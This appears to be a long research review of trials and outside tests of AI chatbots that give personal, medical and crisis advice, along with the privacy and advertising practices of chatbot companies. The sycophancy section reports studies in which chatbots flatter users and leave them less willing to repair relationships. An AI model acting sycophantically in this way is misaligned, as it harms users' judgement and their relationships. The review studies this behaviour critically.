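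This result seems to conflict with the UK trial, in which personal details made people more likely to follow the advice. The two trials used different information and different measures, and either difference might explain the conflict. In the UK, the model had information about the problem the person had brought, while the profile in the Google DeepMind trial was general and the researchers had chosen the topics. Relevant details can improve the advice, but unrelated ones may only seem intrusive. The UK researchers asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked on the same day how people felt about the advice. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

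At the end of the week, the participants thought of unusual uses for a household object with an AI's help. Some of its suggestions were impossible, and people who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of these than the others did. Those with the memory version did accept slightly more of the plausible suggestions, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. If this holds up, memory makes people a little readier to accept suggestions that look sensible, as bad personal advice usually does.

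Memory may also lead people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details they shared grew faster over the week with the chatbot that had memory, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. A user might therefore tell such a chatbot more than she realises, which gives the company more personal data to protect.

Other trials also suggest that people can find a chatbot more personal without valuing its advice more. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), some participants used a stress-management chatbot that remembered measurements from a wearable device, while others used one without this memory. Only the first group praised the chatbot's memory or its use of data. They also found it more personal, but both groups rated the recommendations about the same. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth and in how much they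 adapted to the person's context. After talking to the AI, between 38% and 44% of participants turned against a decision that experts supported, whichever version they had used, so people relied on the AI heavily even without personalisation.

### Good models and poor decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people can get little benefit from a chatbot even when it has the right answer. Their trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, involved 1,298 UK adults and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, named the conditions they thought relevant, and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

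Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
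| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named a relevant condition in their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. About 43% of all participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

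On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69% when conversing with users. The users themselves then named one in about 34% of cases at most. The drop was roughly 26 points between the user and the model, and another 34 or more between the model and the user's decision. This split is approximate because people could also name a condition that the chatbot had not mentioned.

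The first loss came partly from what people left out. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

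Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests using ready-made case descriptions skip this stage. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Persistent memory might supply some of that history, but not a new symptom such as a headache that began an hour ago. Bean and colleagues did not test persistent memory.

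The second loss occurred because people could not pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Readers in the wording experiments also had difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

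In the UK government trial, most people followed the chatbot's advice, whereas many of Bean and colleagues' participants left correct suggestions from AI out of their answers. These results are compatible, because someone who asks about a stressful job may get a concrete step that is easy to take, while someone who asks about a headache gets several possible causes and has to choose between them. Bean and colleagues' participants also had less reason to make an effort, because their illnesses were imaginary.

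Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people. Their success at naming relevant conditions did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Several tests of memory also used AI models to play users, so their results may not apply to real users either.

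The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem even then. The gap may have narrowed considerably if newer models also ask better questions and give clearer recommendations, but only a trial with real people could confirm that.

### Advice that takes the user's side

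A chatbot can communicate clearly and still harm someone by telling her what she wants to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which a Reddit community had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a supportive or disapproving chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

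The table shows how ratings differed after supportive replies, relative to disapproving ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

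The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Supportive replies still raised people's sense of being in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After disapproving replies, 75% of these letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after supportive ones.

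People rated the supportive replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A company that trains its model on users' ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on this stated willingness to return, since Cheng and colleagues did not follow people over time.

Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label weakened the effect on people's judgement, so a company could not fix the problem with either one. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a small student experiment, likewise found that warmer wording did not make people follow advice more overall.

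The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less apologetic. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with a second step that removed any approving language from its replies. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found depended on the disapproving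 replies. It doesn't directly contradict their result, because they measured willingness to repair the relationship rather than blame.

In a longer trial lasting three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects of sycophancy even when compared with a neutral chatbot. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters in which simple approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people than those with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The researchers link the lower satisfaction to a comparison users seem to make between the chatbot and the people in their lives, since users of the sycophantic version felt almost as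 well understood by it as by those people.

These effects appeared even though the chatbot kept no memory of past conversations. A product with persistent memory might produce stronger ones, because it could tailor its agreement to the user's life. Letting users choose a style may not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

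Whether sycophancy makes people act on advice is less clear. In the three-week trial, people reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice. In the UK trial, an overall measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed advice, but a later analysis of its parts linked flattery to a higher chance of following it. The UK researchers did not vary sycophancy, so that link may exist because people who invite flattery are more inclined to follow advice.

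### Whether people feel better afterwards

To test whether the advice helped, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up, when about 6–8% of people in every group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

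People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated in general, or doing almost anything may lift people's mood. With personal details, people did slightly better at follow-up than without them, but no better than the hobby group.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial in which one session with a chatbot built to change how people think about a breakup reduced their distress. The reduction lasted when researchers measured distress again after seven days and, in an exploratory follow-up, after about a month.

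A specialised chatbot may well help more than a general one, but the two trials also used different controls. In the breakup trial, the control group went straight to a survey without talking to the chatbot. In the UK trial, everyone had a friendly 20-minute conversation. If any such conversation helps a little, the benefit would appear in the breakup trial's comparison but cancel out in the UK trial's. The UK result therefore shows only that AI advice did no more for people's well-being than a chat about hobbies, not that the advice was useless.

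### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

Users may not want to be referred from an AI to a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or another person. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other, so some people got the partner they had not chosen. The conversations lasted five minutes. One experiment used GPT-4o, and the next used the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

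Only people who had chosen the AI rated it as better than the human, and for them, being sent to a human meant worse support. But the human was an untrained stranger in an online study, and a nurse or crisis counsellor might do much better. The girl who avoids her mother might also accept a different person. It is therefore important for a chatbot to offer human help that the user would choose.

Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, even those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues ran a separate 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

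Akbulut and colleagues saw a similar shift after five days. People who used the plain chatbot or the version with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person than one that draws on survey answers, and so replaces people more easily. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results cannot establish that the conversations caused the decline.

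A chatbot can also prepare people for human help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions that led people through set steps before a medical appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Doctors who reviewed the conversations found the structured ones more complete and better suited to each patient than those with the plain chatbot, and about as safe. This design suits the 45-year-old woman, who already has a doctor to see. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before their appointments, so their answers cannot show whether the preparation led to better care.

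## Outside tests of health, crisis and teen features in products on the market

Most trials of AI advice use a chatbot that researchers set up for the study, without the banners and alerts of a commercial product. Outside testers use the commercial product itself, posing as patients or teenagers. They can also simulate emergencies that would be too dangerous for a trial, because no real person depends on the answer.

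### Which emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched the first version of ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers based mainly at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it judged the urgency of medical problems. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

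They used 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a severe asthma attack, and wrote each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details in each of the 60 cases. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages quoted another person's opinion, such as a friend who thought it was nothing serious, and some mentioned an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This gave

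**60 cases × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 960 answers**

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care each time. Every message started a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

One researcher collected guidelines from medical societies, and three doctors independently used them to choose the correct level for each case. They settled on a single level for half the cases and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half. Their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But all three co-wrote the study and worked from the same guidelines, so other doctors might disagree with them more often than they disagreed with each other.

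The table covers the cases with a single correct level.

| Correct level of care | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than needed (under-triage) in 52% of emergencies, the figure that drew the most attention. In all of these answers, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

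The 64 emergency answers covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. The researchers then added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those answers right. Across the six emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

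A different selection of emergencies could produce a much higher or lower rate, so 52% is not an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general. A rate across all cases also depends on how many of them are emergencies. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) reused ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic version of each case, including the added ones, and found under-triage in only 5% of 78 answers. The rate was low because most of the cases were not emergencies.

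Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health handles textbook emergencies well but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. In one of the missed cases, the asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble, but then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

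The effect of other people's opinions was smaller than the study's summary suggests. In borderline cases, 13% of answers moved to a different level of care with a quoted opinion, compared with 3% without one. Some of these opinions were falsely alarming and others falsely reassuring. Just over half of the answers that moved, with or without a quoted opinion, became less urgent (21 of 40). Nearly all the changes that followed an opinion stayed within the levels the doctors had accepted. In urgent cases with only one correct level, opinions did not significantly increase under-triage.

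ChatGPT Health also had to state its confidence, which averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for incorrect ones. Among its answers to the same case, confidence did not reliably predict which were right, so a patient could not have used it to spot a missed emergency.

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a US magazine for doctors, the company said that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the study, put daily use of the tool at about 40 million people, but that figure covers health questions to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that it continuously updates the model. The triage results cover three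 days in January, and the company has since launched a newer health feature.

### Whether the answer format caused the misses

The test messages told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided and to answer with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. In a March 2026 reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney blamed these rules for much of the error. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

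The first experiment used 17 scenarios written by AI models under a doctor's direction. The tested models chose the correct level 64% of the time under exam-style rules and 70% when they answered more natural messages without the rules. The difference was much larger in a follow-up on asthma. Three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but in every attempt when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

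The main comparison changed several things at once, including the wording of the message and the form of the answer. For the latest version of the paper, from October 2026, the researchers varied these two factors separately, testing six models on the original 60 cases.

| Message and answer | Correct level, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, one letter | 82% | 17% |
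| Original message, free text | 81% | 35% |
| Message in a patient's words, one letter | 84% | 21% |
| Message in a patient's words, free text | 79% | 50% |

This time, the models missed fewer emergencies when they were forced to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures, and narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. They now argue that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. They also accept that their experiments do not show that the format, rather than the models' ability, causes the failures.

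The rating scale explains part of the 50%. It has no level between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", but many free-text answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The AI judges that scored the answers put this advice in the 24–48 hour group, although a few hours and two days are very different for someone with ketoacidosis. Across all the cases, 60% of free-text answers said the need for more urgent care depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

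The correct answer for the asthma case is also disputed. A doctor who checked a sample of the new answers did not agree that this patient clearly needed the emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, so the headline figure depends largely on how that case is judged.

But the format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original messages about the asthma patient without test results, in all 16 variations and with the same instruction to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health had done so only once. So ChatGPT Health's errors must also have come partly from its underlying model, which the study's log lists as the smaller GPT-5 mini, or from the product built around that model. Newer or larger models are not always safe, since Claude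 Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency department in only 7 of the same 16 variations.

The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results because patients leave out symptoms, as Bean and colleagues found in their trial. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that in a real conversation the model can ask about what is missing. They propose a test with scripted answers to the model's questions. This could settle much of the disagreement, but it would not show whether patients follow advice to go to the emergency department.

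Newer models still seem to under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) examined questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 52% because the cases were different.

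### Crisis banners

When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner that says help is available and links to 988, the US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues first noticed a problem with the banner in the case of a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

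The researchers added five scenarios because a reviewer asked for more cases, bringing the total to seven scenarios and 224 answers. This table sums the counts in the study's supplementary tables.

| Suicidal thoughts in the message | Answers with a banner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 16 of 96 | 17% |
| Active, with no method in mind | 23 of 96 | 24% |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 2 of 32 | 6% |

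The paper describes the pattern as "paradoxically inverted", meaning that the banner appeared more reliably for people at lower risk. The evidence is thin. All 16 banners in the first row came from one scenario, and all 23 in the second row came from another. The researchers also collected the five added scenarios on 27 January, more than two weeks after the original test, and the product may have changed in between. The group with passive thoughts had the fewest banners, though it should have had the most if the pattern were inverted. In their response to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

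Alerts failed to appear in cases involving people who had thought of a method of self-harm, which is less than a plan. Mount Sinai's press release overstates this by saying that users described "specific plans for self-harm".

The banner's unreliability is much better established. ChatGPT Health showed no banner in 183 of the 224 answers (82%), although the doctors thought every one of these patients should see somebody within 48 hours. Test results had no consistent effect. They coincided with the loss of the banner in the first scenario, but in another the banner appeared in all 16 answers with test results and 7 of 16 without them. A user or parent could not predict when it would appear.

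The count covers only banners, so an answer without one could still have urged the patient to get help. In the first scenario, every answer recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. A banner also gives the patient a way to reach a person immediately, which matters most to someone who has no doctor or would not wait two days.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues do not address this finding in their reply, because they tested models outside the product, where no banner could appear. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions does not fully answer it, because a person who mentions suicidal thoughts in her first message may not send another.

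Other tests have found similar gaps in the answers themselves. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) scored chatbots' answers to messages from older people with depression. Where the case called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (October 2026) reported on new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. If so, better detection alone would not fix the missing referrals.

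An escalation path can also fail because few people find it. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search for Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has chosen. Chatterjee warns that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis.

### Teen accounts and parental alerts

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) is based on more than 4,000 prompts. Before the launch, the testers used paid accounts. They registered some with an age of 13 and linked them to a parent's account, and registered others with an age of 17 and no link. They began a second round a week after the launch.

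Some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking, but still used other language that invited teenagers to stay in the chat, even when they described a crisis. It failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense treats as red lines.

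Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to pause its marketing. The rating reflects how severe the group considers the failures as well as how often they occurred, so it does not mean most answers were harmful. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work.

The most striking result concerns parental alerts. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and the parent accounts received no alert about it. This is unlikely to be bad luck. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of no alert on 12 independent accounts would be

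**0.5¹² ≈ 0.02%**

Even if it alerted parents in only a fifth of cases, there would be just a 7% chance of no alert on any of the 12 accounts.

The accounts may not have been independent, though, because one cause could have prevented all the alerts. OpenAI's reviewers might have judged that the testers' messages did not show acute distress or were not genuine. The system might also work less well on accounts with little history. That would be a serious fault, since any family linking its accounts for the first time may have little history too.

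An alert system that misses a crisis can do more harm than no alert system. If the girl's mother has linked their accounts, she may take the lack of an alert as a sign that her daughter is well and ask fewer questions. In the formula for expected harm, this raises the chance that nobody catches a mistake. Common Sense Media similarly warns that the product could give parents false confidence.

The test of alerts checked only for missed alerts, so a system that alerted parents about every conversation would have passed. To measure false alerts, testers would also need to hold ordinary teenage conversations, including sad or angry ones, and count how many led to an alert.

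Earlier tests found that chatbots handled explicit statements better than indirect ones. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but consistently failed to recognise and respond properly to common mental health conditions in young people. The girl's question about her tablets contains no explicit warning sign, so she resembles the teenagers these products served worst.

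Specialised products did not necessarily do better. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (May 2026) described more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions. The group rated one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk, but it also identified a safer design, so the failures are avoidable.

An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to researchers posing as teenagers. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* quotes OpenAI's response that conversations can start harmless and move into sensitive territory, and that its work was ongoing. None of these tests involved a teenager who acted on the advice, but younger teenagers may be more likely to do so. According to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens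 dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, earlier research by Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

### Age checks

The ChatGPT for Teens test provides little evidence of how well OpenAI detects minors who lie about their age, because the testers registered the accounts with teenage birth dates. Common Sense Media (2026) did examine detection in xAI's chatbot Grok, and reported in January that it did not adequately identify users under 18. Grok also had weak safety guardrails and frequently produced sexual and violent material, so teenagers it mistook for adults had little other protection.

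Testing whether a minor can get past age prediction is harder than testing a content filter. OpenAI's system relies partly on how an account is used over time. An adult tester who opens a new account and pretends to be 15 for an afternoon provides little of this information, and may not write like a 15-year-old. If the system treats her as an adult, she can't tell whether it missed the signs of a teenager or correctly detected an adult. A fairer test would, with parental consent, follow teenagers for months as they use their own accounts, registered with a false birth date.

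Adults wrongly placed in the teen version are even harder to count from outside. Testers can show that it happened to one adult, but they would need a large sample of ordinary adult accounts to estimate a rate. OpenAI could estimate it from its identity checks. The share of flagged users who turn out to be adults would be a useful start, although it would miss adults who stay in the teen version because they do not want to show their face or an ID.

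## Privacy: what users believe, what companies do and what courts have ruled

An adult who stays in the teen version of ChatGPT to avoid showing her face gives up some features to protect her privacy. Other people protect theirs by leaving out details when they type, which can make the advice worse. The case for strong privacy is that people who feel safe tell a chatbot more, so it can advise them better. But whatever they tell it also becomes a record that can hurt them later.

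### From feeling safe to getting better advice

The best evidence is about how disclosure affects advice. Kempermann and colleagues found that answers became safer for highly vulnerable clients when the question included facts about those clients. But memory profiles made several models agree with users too readily, so more information does not always help.

There is less evidence that people disclose more because they feel safe. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites studies in which people told chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they told other people, apparently because they felt anonymous and did not fear judgement. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Ten withheld or disguised personal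 details and said this made them far more comfortable sharing their emotions.

The interviews suggest a link but cannot show how strong it is, because the researchers did not vary how private the conversations were. The surveys of users' beliefs did not do this either. An experiment could randomly assign people to an ordinary chat, a temporary chat or a chat with a plain notice about who may read it, then compare what they disclosed and how well the advice suited them.

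Users can sometimes withhold details without getting worse advice. A chatbot rarely needs the user's name, and one woman in the interviews asked for a story about a 65-year-old character with her problems, which still gave the chatbot her approximate age. This kind of disguise could be riskier in a crisis. If the girl with the antidepressants wrote about herself as a character in a novel, the model might continue the story instead of recognising that she was in danger.

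Stored chat records pose a real privacy risk, although its size is unknown. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents. In December 2024, the chatbot company WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs. In August 2025, researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, some of which contained medical records and passport numbers.

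### What users believe

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, ranking them above emails but below text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

The researchers see a gap between people's concerns and their behaviour. The two can be compatible, since patients consider their medical history sensitive and still share it with a doctor. But these users expected less confidentiality from the chatbot than patients usually expect from a doctor. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

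Each participant also rated 30 invented scenarios in which somebody else received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had agreed. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made a clear difference, and even these effects were small. With all three protections, sharing scored about 41 out of 100 for appropriateness. Without any of them, the estimated score was

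**41.4 − 4.2 − 1.4 − 2.0 ≈ 34**

Participants rated the acceptability of sharing below the neutral point of 50 even with every protection in place. They rated telling people that a company had collected their data about as highly as asking them beforehand. Surprisingly, they found sharing with a hospital no more acceptable than sharing with an insurer or a big technology company. Participants may object to any sharing, or they may have stopped noticing the details after reading many similar paragraphs.

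People said they were more willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history (an average of 63 out of 100) than to their devices (21) or email (17) in return for more personal answers. Users may therefore accept persistent memory more easily than a chatbot that reads their other accounts.

Some users also think the law protects their chats in ways it does not. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people, seven of whom assumed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA covered their chats. HIPAA is a US law that binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, but generally not the makers of general-purpose chatbots. The paper's abstract attributes the mistake to participants in general, although only a third made it. A larger group, 17 participants, had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and 13 never read privacy policies.

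The interviews took place in August and September 2024 with 21 people, who cannot represent all users. Christakis reports that 76% of UK users in one study lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, but he credits the same figure to two different papers. He also cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training.

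In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 26% of people who used chatbots for health were uncomfortable sharing personal health information with one. These people had already chosen to use a chatbot for health, while Consumer Reports asked adults in general, so Pew's figure does not show that Americans have stopped caring about privacy.

### What companies do with the conversations

Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of five consumer chatbots as they stood on 23 February 2026. Companies change these rules often. He examined what the companies disclose, not what happens inside their systems.

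| Chatbot | Training on ordinary chats | How long reviewed or flagged chats can be kept | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | No separate period clearly stated | US test on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years, even after the user deletes them | None |
| Claude | On by default since September 2025 | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; safety scores: up to 7 years | None |
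| Grok | On by default | No separate period stated | None disclosed, but Elon Musk had announced plans |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | No period stated | None disclosed |

Users of the first four can turn training off, but the setting can have other effects. On Gemini, turning off "Keep Activity" also stops the service from saving chat history. On Claude, allowing training also lets Anthropic keep a user's data for up to five years instead of 30 days, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. On ChatGPT and Grok, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. If the 45-year-old woman opts out and later clicks thumbs-up on a helpful answer about her medication, she may undo her choice for that conversation.

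The four services that offer temporary or incognito chats do not use them for training. The companies still keep these chats for a limited time, up to about 30 days on ChatGPT, so they are not secret.

Turning off training does not stop people from reading a chat. All five companies reserve the right to let staff or contractors read some conversations, for example to investigate misuse. Google and Anthropic separate chats from the user's account before review, but a story about a divorce or a rare illness can identify somebody even if the chat contains no names. Users generally cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular chat.

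Google gives the plainest warning, telling Gemini users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. But a user who follows it will leave out facts a good adviser needs, such as an illness or debt that makes standard advice unsafe for them.

Users may also worry that a model trained on their chats will repeat their secrets to strangers. Models can memorise text, and Christakis describes a study in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel by asking it to continue passages. But an attacker looking for a private chat usually doesn't know any of its text to start from, and Christakis found few public cases of mainstream chatbots revealing identifiable private conversations. Human readers, leaks and courts are probably a greater risk for most users.

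### Advertising

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. On 9 February 2026, the company began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis reports that the ads are labelled and appear below the answers, and that OpenAI excludes them from temporary chats and sensitive or regulated topics. Advertisers receive overall performance figures, not conversations.

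Personalised ads are on by default. If memory is also on, OpenAI can use past chats and stored memories to choose which ads users see. Users can turn off personalisation, so that ads depend only on the current conversation, or pay for a plan without ads. Keeping ads out of a conversation about antidepressants does not in itself prevent what a user said there from influencing an ad in a later chat about travel.

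OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true, ads give the company a reason to keep people chatting and to store more of what they say. A duty of loyalty would address this kind of conflict of interest. Altman defends ads as a way to offer AI to people who cannot pay. This is a serious argument, because those people may also be the least able to afford a doctor or a lawyer, but it also means that the users who see the ads are those with the fewest alternatives.

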